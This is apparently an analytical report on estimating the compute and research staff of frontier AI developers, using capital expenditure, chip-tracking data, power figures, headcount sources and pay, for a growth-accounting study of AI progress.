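The nine-month figures come from a Turkish finance site's article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), and count only purchases of property and equipment. Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and gets more than $515 billion for the same period. The definition also affects figures for a single quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $75.8 billion for Amazon's third quarter, about $3 billion less than Fitzgerald.

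### Why capital expenditure isn't research compute

Much of the money buys buildings. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and 35% to data centers, whose parts last between seven and 40. If the same split applied to the whole $51.4 billion, the yearly cost of using what Alphabet bought that quarter would be:

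> $33.4 billion ÷ 6 + $18.0 billion ÷ (7 to 40) = $6.0–8.1 billion

So the quarter's capital expenditure is six to nine times the yearly cost of the assets it paid for. The split between servers and buildings is also hard to follow over time. In July, S&P Global (2026) described Alphabet's planned spending as 60% servers and 40% data centers and networking equipment, which groups networking equipment with data centers instead of servers.

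Other companies use many of the chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter total, and the rest includes warehouses. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

Companies also spend the money before they can use the computing it pays for, years before in the case of buildings. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, though it later cut this to weeks. New chips can take longer to install. Overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 in early 2025, months after the buyers had received the servers.

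Capital expenditure leaves out some of the capacity that a company rents. S&P Global noted that Alphabet has been adding expensive cloud capacity from other companies because it can't build fast enough. Meta owns only 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. The 80% that its partners are paying for doesn't appear in Meta's spending. But at least some of Microsoft's rented capacity seems to count as capital expenditure, probably as finance leases. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes a $5 billion cut in Microsoft's 2026 capital expenditure forecast to delays in capacity from third parties.

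These problems matter more because capital expenditure and compute grow at different rates. In 2025, capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%, while newly installed AI compute worldwide grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Compute grew faster because chips became cheaper per unit of computation, by about 30% a year on past trends, and AI probably took a larger share of the spending. A study that used 70% as the growth rate of compute would underestimate that growth by 0.46 on a logarithmic scale. If r is 1 and a is 0.6, its residual would be 0.28 too large.

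### From chips sold to chips used

Epoch AI gets closer to the developers' compute by tracking chips from seller to owner to user, with a dataset for each step. The sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and draw on earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. This measures capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

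By the end of 2025, the world's chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Google owned roughly a quarter of the total sold and Meta a tenth. *AI Chip Owners* lists a sizable minority under "Other" because Epoch AI can't identify every buyer.

The last step is to work out who uses the chips. The estimates below cover each developer's total compute, both for research and for serving users.

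| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own statement of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
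| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements and data-center estimates |

OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an interest in appearing well ahead, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a larger error. The same document estimates that xAI has 635,000 H100-equivalents, with an upper limit of 787,000, and the estimates still change between versions.

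The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, so its total probably leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so worldwide chip sales are a poor guide to any one developer's compute. For example, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold.

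### Turning megawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI starts with the power that a typical server draws for each chip in it, and adds an allowance for other computing equipment, 14% in the median case:

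> H100-equivalents = power ÷ power per chip × H100-equivalents per chip

| Chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W × 1.14 = 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W × 1.14 = 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Mix of 1.48 to 1 | 1,710 W on average | 1.62 on average | 945 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chip mix at the end of 2025. At 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 1,900 megawatts would hold 1.8 million. Epoch AI's median is slightly lower (1.74 million), partly because the full model includes older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt.

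OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The total would be 1.3 million if all of the capacity were H100s and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covered only its computers or whole data centers, which also use electricity for cooling and other building systems. The total can be 1.1 to 1.7 times what the computers use. If OpenAI meant the total, the same calculation would give only 1.1 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, because companies in the industry more often quote the power of the computers alone and because the resulting chip count would look surprisingly low.

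OpenAI's cloud spending provides a separate check on the estimates from power. Converted at rental prices of the time, it implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% above it. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold during 2025 according to the spending figures, compared with 4.5-fold according to the power figures. The difference is 0.33 on a natural-log scale, which would change the residual by 0.20. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because converting a year's spending into a year-end stock takes more assumptions, and that seems right. However, OpenAI rounded its power figure for 2024 to 0.6 gigawatts, which could make it up to 8% too high or too low.

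### xAI's chips in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, filed a prospectus in May 2026 that breaks out its spending on AI. The investor Tunguz calculates that $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion capital expenditure in 2025 went to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion total, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). Alphabet and Meta publish no such breakdown. SpaceX's figures aren't for xAI alone, though, because its AI segment includes the social network X.

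The prospectus also gives some indication of how computing expenses divide between research and serving users. SpaceX's expense for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion in research and development and by $412 million in cost of revenue. Research therefore accounted for 78% of the increase, while at OpenAI it used about half of all compute that year. The indication is rough because the figures leave out depreciation on the AI chips, which rose by another $1.67 billion, and because some of the cost of revenue comes from running X.

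Most of xAI's chips are in two groups of data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Until May 2026, Epoch AI could assume that xAI used all of these chips. SpaceX then rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026). SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and made a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI.

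| Colossus 1 and 2 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of end-2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, all for xAI | 554,000 | |
| Mid-2026, owned by SpaceX | 1.4 million | 2.5 |
| Mid-2026, after subtracting Colossus 1 | 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Same capacity, after also subtracting Google's chips | 0.8 million | 1.5 |

The compute SpaceX owns grew 2.5-fold in half a year, but the compute xAI could use at most doubled, so using the first to measure the second would overstate xAI's growth. The last row may still be too high, because it counts the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents, and Anthropic's later prospectus describes a much larger contract. But Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

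Google's side of the deal also shows that spending can be a misleading guide to chip counts. If the 110,000 chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $11.50 per chip-hour. A survey from August 2025 put the price of a GB200 at $3.30 an hour. Dividing Google's rent by that price would give more than three times the actual number of chips. It isn't public whether the chips are for DeepMind or for Google's cloud customers.

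### Counting data centers from above

Companies can't easily hide a large data center, so analysts can estimate its capacity without the owner's help. They study satellite images for finished buildings, electrical equipment and cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units roughly indicate how much power the site can use. Permits, such as those for backup generators, also indicate planned power. Analysts then convert the power estimate into an estimated number of chips, as they do for OpenAI.

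The method is weakest on timing. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025 and a second 110,000 by April 2026. Its satellite-based model still showed only the first group in January. SpaceX reported a capacity of 1.0 gigawatt for March 31, 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. If the second group had been fully running by December 31, 2025, the year-end capacity of Colossus would have been 832,000 H100-equivalents instead of 554,000.

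Satellite images also can't show what is inside a building or who is using it. A megawatt of GB200s does 1.8 times as much computation as a megawatt of H100s, but both need about the same cooling. At the end of 2025, Amazon had about 470,000 H100-equivalents of its own chips at a campus in Indiana that it is widely reported to have built for Anthropic. It had about 200,000 more at a site in Mississippi, which at least one industry analyst has linked to Anthropic, though other customers may use it too. Together the two sites would account for 56% of Anthropic's estimated compute. The rest is at sites Anthropic shares with many other tenants.

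OpenAI is harder to follow this way, because in 2025 it spread its compute over more sites. A tally of large, recognizable campuses would therefore cover most of xAI's compute but much less of OpenAI's. The tally would also overstate the growth of a developer that moved from rented space in ordinary data centers to its own campus.

### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

The estimate for Google DeepMind starts from Google's whole stock of chips:

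> 4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind = 1.58 million

The number of chips Google owns is fairly well known, to within about 17%, but the 0.46 used for DeepMind's share of Google's compute is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI starts from Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. It assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half, because business customers use Gemini through Google's cloud, and 57% of the other half, which also runs search, advertising and translation. Google didn't say whether "half" referred to dollars, power or computation.

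SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. That would leave only 10% for every other use outside the cloud business, including the Gemini app, search and advertising. Either this estimate or Google's statement is therefore probably misleading.

The estimate for Meta works the same way. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta uses most of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements to show people on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls the assumed range for the lab's share, 33% to 80%, "pretty rough".

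Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this still leaves a wide range for the core business's share of AI spending. Suppose 70% of capital expenditure was for AI and the other 30% all went to the core business. If the core business took 51% in total, its AI systems got 21 of the 70 percentage points, or 30% of the AI spending. If it took 80%, they got 71%. Meta (2026) was no more specific about 2026, attributing the growth in its capital expenditure to "our Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts and core business".

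The closest Alphabet comes to reporting DeepMind's costs is an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says primarily reflects shared AI research and development. This expense was $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. But it includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. It grew 1.6-fold in 2025, while Google's stock of working chips grew 3.6-fold. DeepMind's research compute could have grown at either rate or at a different one.

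Errors in the assumed shares matter most for the growth rate, which an attribution study needs. Google gave no breakdown of its compute for 2024, so Epoch AI extended its 2025 estimate of DeepMind's share backwards with a wider range. The median share hardly changed, from 44% to 46%, so DeepMind's estimated 3.8-fold growth in compute comes almost entirely from the growth of Google's total stock. Epoch AI's ranges also allow for DeepMind's share rising from a third to a half, which would mean 5.3-fold growth, or falling from a half to a third, which would mean 2.4-fold growth. The residual would differ by 0.49 between these two cases, about half of a typical year's growth in algorithmic efficiency.

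Those totals cover both research and running Gemini for users. If research took between half and three-quarters of DeepMind's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, DeepMind had 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Including the uncertainty in the total widens that range to between 0.5 and 1.9 million.

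## Counting research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

The growth-accounting equation includes the growth of research staff, weighted by 1 − a, as well as the growth of research compute. Anthropic's prospectus gives an official total headcount, and press reports give rough totals for OpenAI. No public source regularly reports how many people do research at either company, so analysts have to estimate the number from job titles, job postings or an assumed share of the total.

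### How fast the two companies have grown

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier, as Financial Express (2026) reports from the amended filing. That implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. Revenue over the preceding twelve months rose about 13-fold to $35 billion, so it was about $2.7 billion a year earlier. Anthropic put revenue per employee at $1.4 million for that earlier date, which implies a similar headcount of a little over 1,900. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports a filed figure of about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

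Earlier figures come from the press. In late 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people that year, and that OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770. In March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, the Financial Times put OpenAI's workforce at 4,500, citing two people with knowledge of the matter.

| Company | Period | Headcount | Growth per year |
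|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5× |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | About 3× |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2025 | 940 to 1,960 | 2.7× |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to September 2026 | 1,960 to 5,300 | 2.7× |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | About 2.1× |
| OpenAI | March to December 2026, planned | 4,500 to 8,000 | About 2.1× |

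Anthropic's workforce has grown at an almost constant rate since the end of 2024, while growth in its compute spending has fluctuated. Faster hiring is therefore unlikely to explain any speedup in Anthropic's research in 2026, unless the company started hiring a different mix of people.

### Epoch AI's staff records

Epoch AI's database on AI companies is the most convenient public collection of headcounts, but it is small. It has 51 staff records for 11 companies, compared with 74 revenue records. Each staff record gives a number, the date it applies to, the source and its publication date, and usually a confidence grade. A record can cover a whole company, the AI division of a larger company, a single division or role, or contractors (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*).

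In the confidence grades for headcounts, "Confident" means that the number is specific and comes from an official or primary source. "Likely" is for credible news reports, and "Uncertain" is for weaker sources or vague claims. These grades don't stand for numerical ranges, unlike those in Epoch AI's database of models.

A headcount from an official source may not measure what an analyst needs. Epoch AI records 52 employees for OpenAI on December 31, 2016, based on the tax form of OpenAI's nonprofit. But the form gives the total number of people employed during the calendar year, including those who left before December. Epoch AI also notes that The New York Times reported the same number, probably from the same form.

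In September 2025, the database had 40 staff records, of which 16 named a division. It has since grown to 51 records, but still only 16 name a division, so the additions have done little to help analysts separate researchers from other staff.

Epoch AI bases its staff counts on company statements and press reports, and leaves out counts sold by market-research firms such as RocketReach. For OpenAI, the two kinds of count agreed until the end of 2023, but the market-research counts were about twice as high after that. The gap is hard to explain because the firms don't publish their methods. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has, however, cautioned against the higher numbers.

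An analyst who used a press count for one year and a market-research count for the next could record a doubling of staff that never happened, which would add 0.69 to log staff growth. If r is 1 and compute's weight a is 0.6, the residual would be 0.28 too small. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts for OpenAI might contain a similar jump even though they all come from one commercial database, PitchBook.

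### Counting researchers from LinkedIn profiles

LinkedIn is a networking site where people publish their own work histories. Its profiles are the obvious place to look for job titles, and both academic researchers and commercial data firms use them. To count a company's researchers, an analyst would go through four steps:

1. Collect the profiles of people who list the company as their current employer. This misses employees without a profile and includes former employees who haven't updated theirs.
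2. Match different names for the same employer. "DeepMind" and "Google DeepMind" should count as one company, but someone at the lab may also just write "Google".
3. Decide who is a researcher, using keywords in job titles and descriptions or a language model that reads the whole profile.
4. Check a sample of people whose real jobs are known, and use the errors in that sample to correct the count.

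For the last step, the analyst needs to know the count's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people counted who are researchers, and recall is the share of the company's researchers whom the count includes.

> estimated true count = people counted × precision ÷ recall

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) provides some numbers to try this on. The study estimates how many people in a pool of three million consultants could do machine-learning research, and tests its method on AI companies. For OpenAI, a strict definition found 391 researchers and a broad one found 671. Suppose the strict count has 90% precision and 70% recall, and the broad one has 60% precision and 80% recall:

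> strict: 391 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 503
>
> broad: 671 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 503

With these invented error rates, two different counts lead to the same estimate. But if the strict count's recall were only 50%, the estimate would be 704. The correction is only as reliable as the sample used to measure the error rates, and recall is particularly hard to measure because the analyst needs to know about researchers who have no profile.

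The study's results show how much the count depends on such choices. It includes up to six counts for each company and a final estimate with a range.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Separate counts of researchers | Final estimate | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 175–845 | 96 | 61–173 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 801–1,900 | 237 | 166–414 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 76–276 | 9 | 1–26 |
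| Mistral AI | 440 | 32–100 | 27 | 12–57 |

The final estimates are far too low to use as counts of research staff. Anthropic could not do its research with nine people, and Mistral, a much smaller French developer, cannot plausibly have three times as many researchers. For OpenAI, even the top of the range is below the lowest of the six separate counts. The study may define research talent very narrowly, or its method may suit consulting firms better than AI developers. Most people at consulting firms who look like machine-learning researchers may actually do other work, so a large downward correction could be right for those firms but wrong for OpenAI.

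The same problem can distort estimates of how fast a single company's research staff is growing. If a classifier finds 80% of researchers and wrongly counts 5% of everyone else, it could overstate that growth when the company hires salespeople faster than researchers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Researchers | 400 | 1,000 |
| Researchers counted (80%) | 320 | 800 |
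| Others counted by mistake (5%) | 30 | 200 |
| Total counted | 350 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 80% |

The classifier's error rates have not changed, but its precision has dropped because non-researchers now make up a larger share of staff. If the analyst keeps using the old precision, the corrected count for the larger company is 1,143 instead of 1,000, and research staff seem to have grown 2.9-fold instead of 2.5-fold. To measure growth, the analyst therefore has to check a new sample each time the company's mix of staff changes.

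### Vague titles and late updates

Job titles are especially uninformative at Anthropic. According to *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), all of the company's technical staff have the title "Member of Technical Staff". Counting everyone with that title as a researcher would include engineers who work on products, but excluding them would miss most of the researchers. OpenAI hires both research scientists and research engineers, and expects both to contribute to research. Meta tends to use "Research Scientist" even for jobs that involve a lot of engineering. A keyword search of job titles can therefore undercount researchers at one company and overcount them at another.

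Author lists avoid the problem of job titles, because a paper or a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) lists people who worked on it. Anthropic says all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. But an author list covers one project over its whole duration. It can include people who have since left or who work elsewhere, and it omits researchers whose work the company keeps secret. If a developer publishes less, a count based on authors can fall while its research staff grows.

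Profiles also go out of date. If new employees wait three months before adding their job to LinkedIn, a company growing 2.7-fold a year will look 22% smaller than it is. This doesn't affect the measured growth rate as long as growth and the delay stay constant, but a hiring surge or freeze will show up three months late. Former employees inflate the count until they update their profiles. This probably affects OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI is older and has had more time to accumulate former employees.

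Contractors also make headcounts inconsistent. In early March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs for people to produce or label training data. The other large developers also rely on human labelers but tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). If a developer employs its labelers directly, its headcount includes people whom another developer would pay through a supplier. You et al. therefore define full-company counts as full-time, permanent staff, but a newspaper's source may not exclude contractors.

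Researchers face legal obstacles to collecting profiles. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits scraping, the automatic copying of its pages. In 2022, a US appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ Labs, the company that had scraped them, had broken the user agreement. European data-protection law also covers personal information that people have made public. Researchers therefore have a reason to buy counts from a data firm, whose methods they can't inspect, or to keep their own data private, which prevents others from checking it.

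### Checking outside counts against Anthropic's filing

Analysts can now test outside estimates of Anthropic's total workforce. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* said the company had more than 800 employees. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) put the number at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. The third column below gives estimates for the months between the filed figures, based on a steady growth rate.

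| Outside count | Date | Estimate from filed figures | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 800 (The Decoder) | May 2025 | About 1,350 | 41% too low |
| 2,000 on LinkedIn (*How much technical talent is there?*) | Published March 2026 | 1,960 in September 2025, about 3,200 in March 2026 | Between 2% too high and 38% too low |
| Roughly 5,000 (Mentat) | June 2026 | About 3,800 | 32% too high |

"More than 800" was technically true, but Anthropic already had 940 employees five months earlier, so The Decoder may have repeated an old figure. The LinkedIn total could be nearly exact or badly out of date, depending on when the study collected the profiles.

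These errors are much worse in combination. Anthropic's staff would have grown 6.3-fold in about a year from The Decoder's count to Mentat's, compared with 2.8-fold in the filed figures, a difference of 0.80 in natural log terms. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, a study that used the two outside counts would get a residual 0.32 too small, which is about a third of a typical year's growth in algorithmic efficiency.

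There is no filing to check OpenAI's numbers against. The LinkedIn total of 6,500 is 44% higher than the Financial Times' figure for March 2026, and if the profiles are from 2025, when OpenAI was smaller, the real gap is wider. The LinkedIn total therefore seems too high for OpenAI, while the one for Anthropic was either about right or too low, so no single correction factor would work for both companies.

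### What job postings show

Job postings are public, come directly from the companies, and describe the work in more detail than a LinkedIn title does. Denain and Hutcheson classified the jobs that frontier developers were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related roles | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related roles a year earlier | 17% | 18% |

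The sales category includes technical employees who help customers use AI. These jobs made up 11% of openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI, which is another reason not to count all technical staff as researchers.

Denain and Hutcheson also report that OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, about 3% of its listings. OpenAI therefore had about 700 openings in total, and about 50 in research. If it had only 96 researchers, as *How much technical talent is there?* estimates, even one hire per research posting would have increased their number by about half.

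But the number of postings can differ from the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a company might hire ten people through one posting for a research engineer, or nobody. Twenty openings on a team could mean that the team is large and growing, or that it doesn't exist yet. Companies may also leave a posting up permanently for a job they always want to fill. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a small commercial tracker, lists an OpenAI posting for a safety researcher that had been open for 3.2 years as of August 2026. An analyst who counted one hire for each posting that disappeared would miss anyone hired through that one while it stayed up.

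Classifying the postings is also difficult. A search for the word "research" finds Anthropic's *Recruiter, AI Research*, which is a personnel job. It also finds an OpenAI posting on FirstIn's list for a research engineer in "Applied Engineering", which may or may not be a research job. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, however, describes the role as one for "a researcher" and includes work on OpenAI's largest training runs. An analyst has to read the descriptions to tell research jobs from others. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, gave that work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and then questioned most of its findings. Using such a tool makes it practical to process hundreds of descriptions, but a sample of the results still needs to be checked.

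Epoch AI now saves Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings every day, so its archive keeps postings that the companies later delete. *Leading AI companies* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists this archive as "Frontier Lab Hiring". Analysts can use it to see how long a job stays open and when a company's priorities change, but they can't tell from a deleted posting whether the company hired someone or gave up looking.

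### From all staff to research staff

Total headcount can substitute for a count of researchers only while researchers remain a constant share of the workforce, which is doubtful for Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that the company said in September 2025 it would triple its workforce outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold that year to meet customer demand. The large share of sales jobs in its postings six months later fits that plan.

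Anthropic's workforce grew by about 3,340 people between September 2025 and September 2026. The table is calculated as if 40% of its employees, or 784 people, were research staff at the start and nobody left. The 40% is only an example. The last column shows the error in the residual if a study used growth in total headcount, again with r = 1 and a = 0.6.

| Research share of new staff | Research staff, September 2026 | Growth in research staff | Residual too small by |
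|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (as in the March 2026 postings) | 1,185 | 1.5× | 0.23 |
| 25% | 1,619 | 2.1× | 0.11 |
| 40% | 2,120 | 2.7× | 0 |

If Anthropic hired in the proportions it advertised, its research staff grew by half while its total staff almost tripled. A study based on total headcount would then attribute progress to new researchers that might have come from AI. The 12% figure is probably too low, though, because research staff includes engineers who build the systems for training models, and Denain and Hutcheson may have classified some of them under engineering. Anthropic was hiring people to build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, and that work should count as research whatever the job title.

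The size of the error also depends on the starting share. If only 20% of Anthropic's employees were research staff in September 2025, hiring at 12% would have doubled their number, and the residual would be 0.12 too small instead of 0.23. Nobody outside the company knows which starting share is more accurate.

The calculation is even less certain for OpenAI. If it added 3,500 people in 2026 as planned, and 7% of them were researchers, it would gain about 245 researchers. But the Financial Times reported only that most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, so the share of researchers could be far from 7%.

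Anthropic must have some of the missing numbers. Mint reports from the prospectus that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company needs a count of its engineers in both periods to calculate that. Such a count would still include engineers who build products, but it would measure research staff better than total headcount does because it would exclude sales staff.

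## Pay as a measure of researcher quality

A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as someone who invents a training method the whole industry adopts. Economists have the same problem when they count workers with different education and experience, and they usually deal with it by weighting workers by their wages.

### Weighting workers by wage

The simplest version takes one pay grade as the unit and counts everyone else as a multiple of it:

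> effective labor = sum over all grades of (people in the grade × pay in the grade ÷ pay in the lowest grade)

Suppose a developer pays junior researchers $300,000 a year and senior researchers $1.2 million. Each senior researcher then counts as four juniors.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | 80 | 120 | 1.5× |
| Senior researchers | 20 | 60 | 3× |
| Headcount | 100 | 180 | 1.8× |
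| Effective labor, in juniors | 160 | 360 | 2.25× |

A study that used headcount would underestimate labor growth by 0.22 on a log scale. If r is 1 and compute's weight a is 0.6, the study's residual would be 0.09 too large.

Pay usually changes between the two years, so economists tend to use a version with growth rates:

> growth of effective labor = sum over all grades of (the grade's share of the wage bill × growth in the number of people in it)

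The shares are averages over the two years. In the example, the formula also gives 2.25-fold growth. If everyone's pay doubled in the second year, the shares and the result would stay the same. If only senior pay doubled, the formula would give 2.35-fold growth, a small error. The total wage bill would then rise 3.75-fold, so it is a bad substitute for effective labor.

The method assumes that pay is proportional to contribution, so someone who earns four times as much adds four times as much to research. The usual justification is competition. If a company paid a researcher much less than their work was worth, a rival could profitably offer more.

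### Where pay data come from

| Source | What it gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Salary ranges, which California requires | Stock, bonuses, and where in the range a new employee lands |
| US visa filings | Base salary, job title and workplace | Equity, and everyone who doesn't need a visa |
| Self-reported pay sites | Salary and stock by job level | People who don't report, and a reliable value for private shares |
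| Company accounts | Total personnel cost, including stock | Any split by role or grade |
| Press reports | A few very large offers | Ordinary pay, the conditions, and often whether the person accepted |

Employers have to submit visa filings, which the US Department of Labor publishes, but the filings are a flawed measure of pay. One employee can appear several times because employers file again for extensions, and the filings give base salary, which is the smaller part of pay at these companies. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that stock made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.711 billion personnel cost in the third quarter of 2026.

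Leaving out stock also distorts relative pay, which determines the weights. Microsoft reportedly offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and stock worth nearly $2 million, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the stock vests over four years, such an engineer earns about $900,000 a year. That engineer would count as 2 colleagues with a $200,000 salary and no stock if weighted by salary, but as 4.5 if weighted by total pay.

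Sites that collect self-reported pay do include stock, but their stock figures are imprecise. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) combined data from two of these sites, levels.fyi and aipaygrad.es, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Their 90% interval was $140,000 to $160,000 for base salary and $35,000 to $490,000 for equity. They warn that the estimates may be especially unreliable for young companies, whose shares are hard to value.

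Accounts of foreign subsidiaries can be more detailed. Anthropic's British subsidiary grew from six employees to 43 in 2024, and its staff costs rose from £3.6 million to £24 million, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. The £24 million included £12.3 million in wages and £9.6 million in share-based payments. Cost per head fell slightly, from £600,000 to about £560,000, so in this case staff costs were a fair guide to headcount. The accounts don't show how many of the 43 were researchers.

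At the other extreme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, as reported in *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026). Altman was describing a competitor's offers, not payments. But if someone accepted a $100 million bonus and an analyst spread it over four years, the new employee would count as 76 researchers at the median cost of $330,000 per person that Cottier and colleagues used.

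### Does pay follow contribution?

Pay that high can make sense because developers spend so much on compute that a small improvement in how they use it is worth a lot of money. Anthropic charged at least $5.93 billion of compute to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a researcher who made that compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $59 million in six months. A company that believed it had found such a researcher would be right to offer tens of millions of dollars.

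The same arithmetic shows why rising pay is a bad measure of rising quality. A year earlier, when the compute bill for those activities was about $1.2 billion, the same 1% would have been worth $12 million. The researcher's work would be worth more in 2026 because the company had more chips, even though the researcher was no more skilled. The growth-accounting equation already counts the chips, so treating the higher pay as better labor would count them twice. Comparing researchers' pay within one company at one time avoids this problem, as long as the company pays them according to their contribution.

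Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's offers and, according to TechRepublic, said that an engineer whose name Mark Zuckerberg hits with a dart shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Amodei had an interest in saying this, since he was explaining to his own staff why they would get less than Meta was offering. But if he is even partly right, a tenfold difference in pay can reflect which people a rival happened to pursue.

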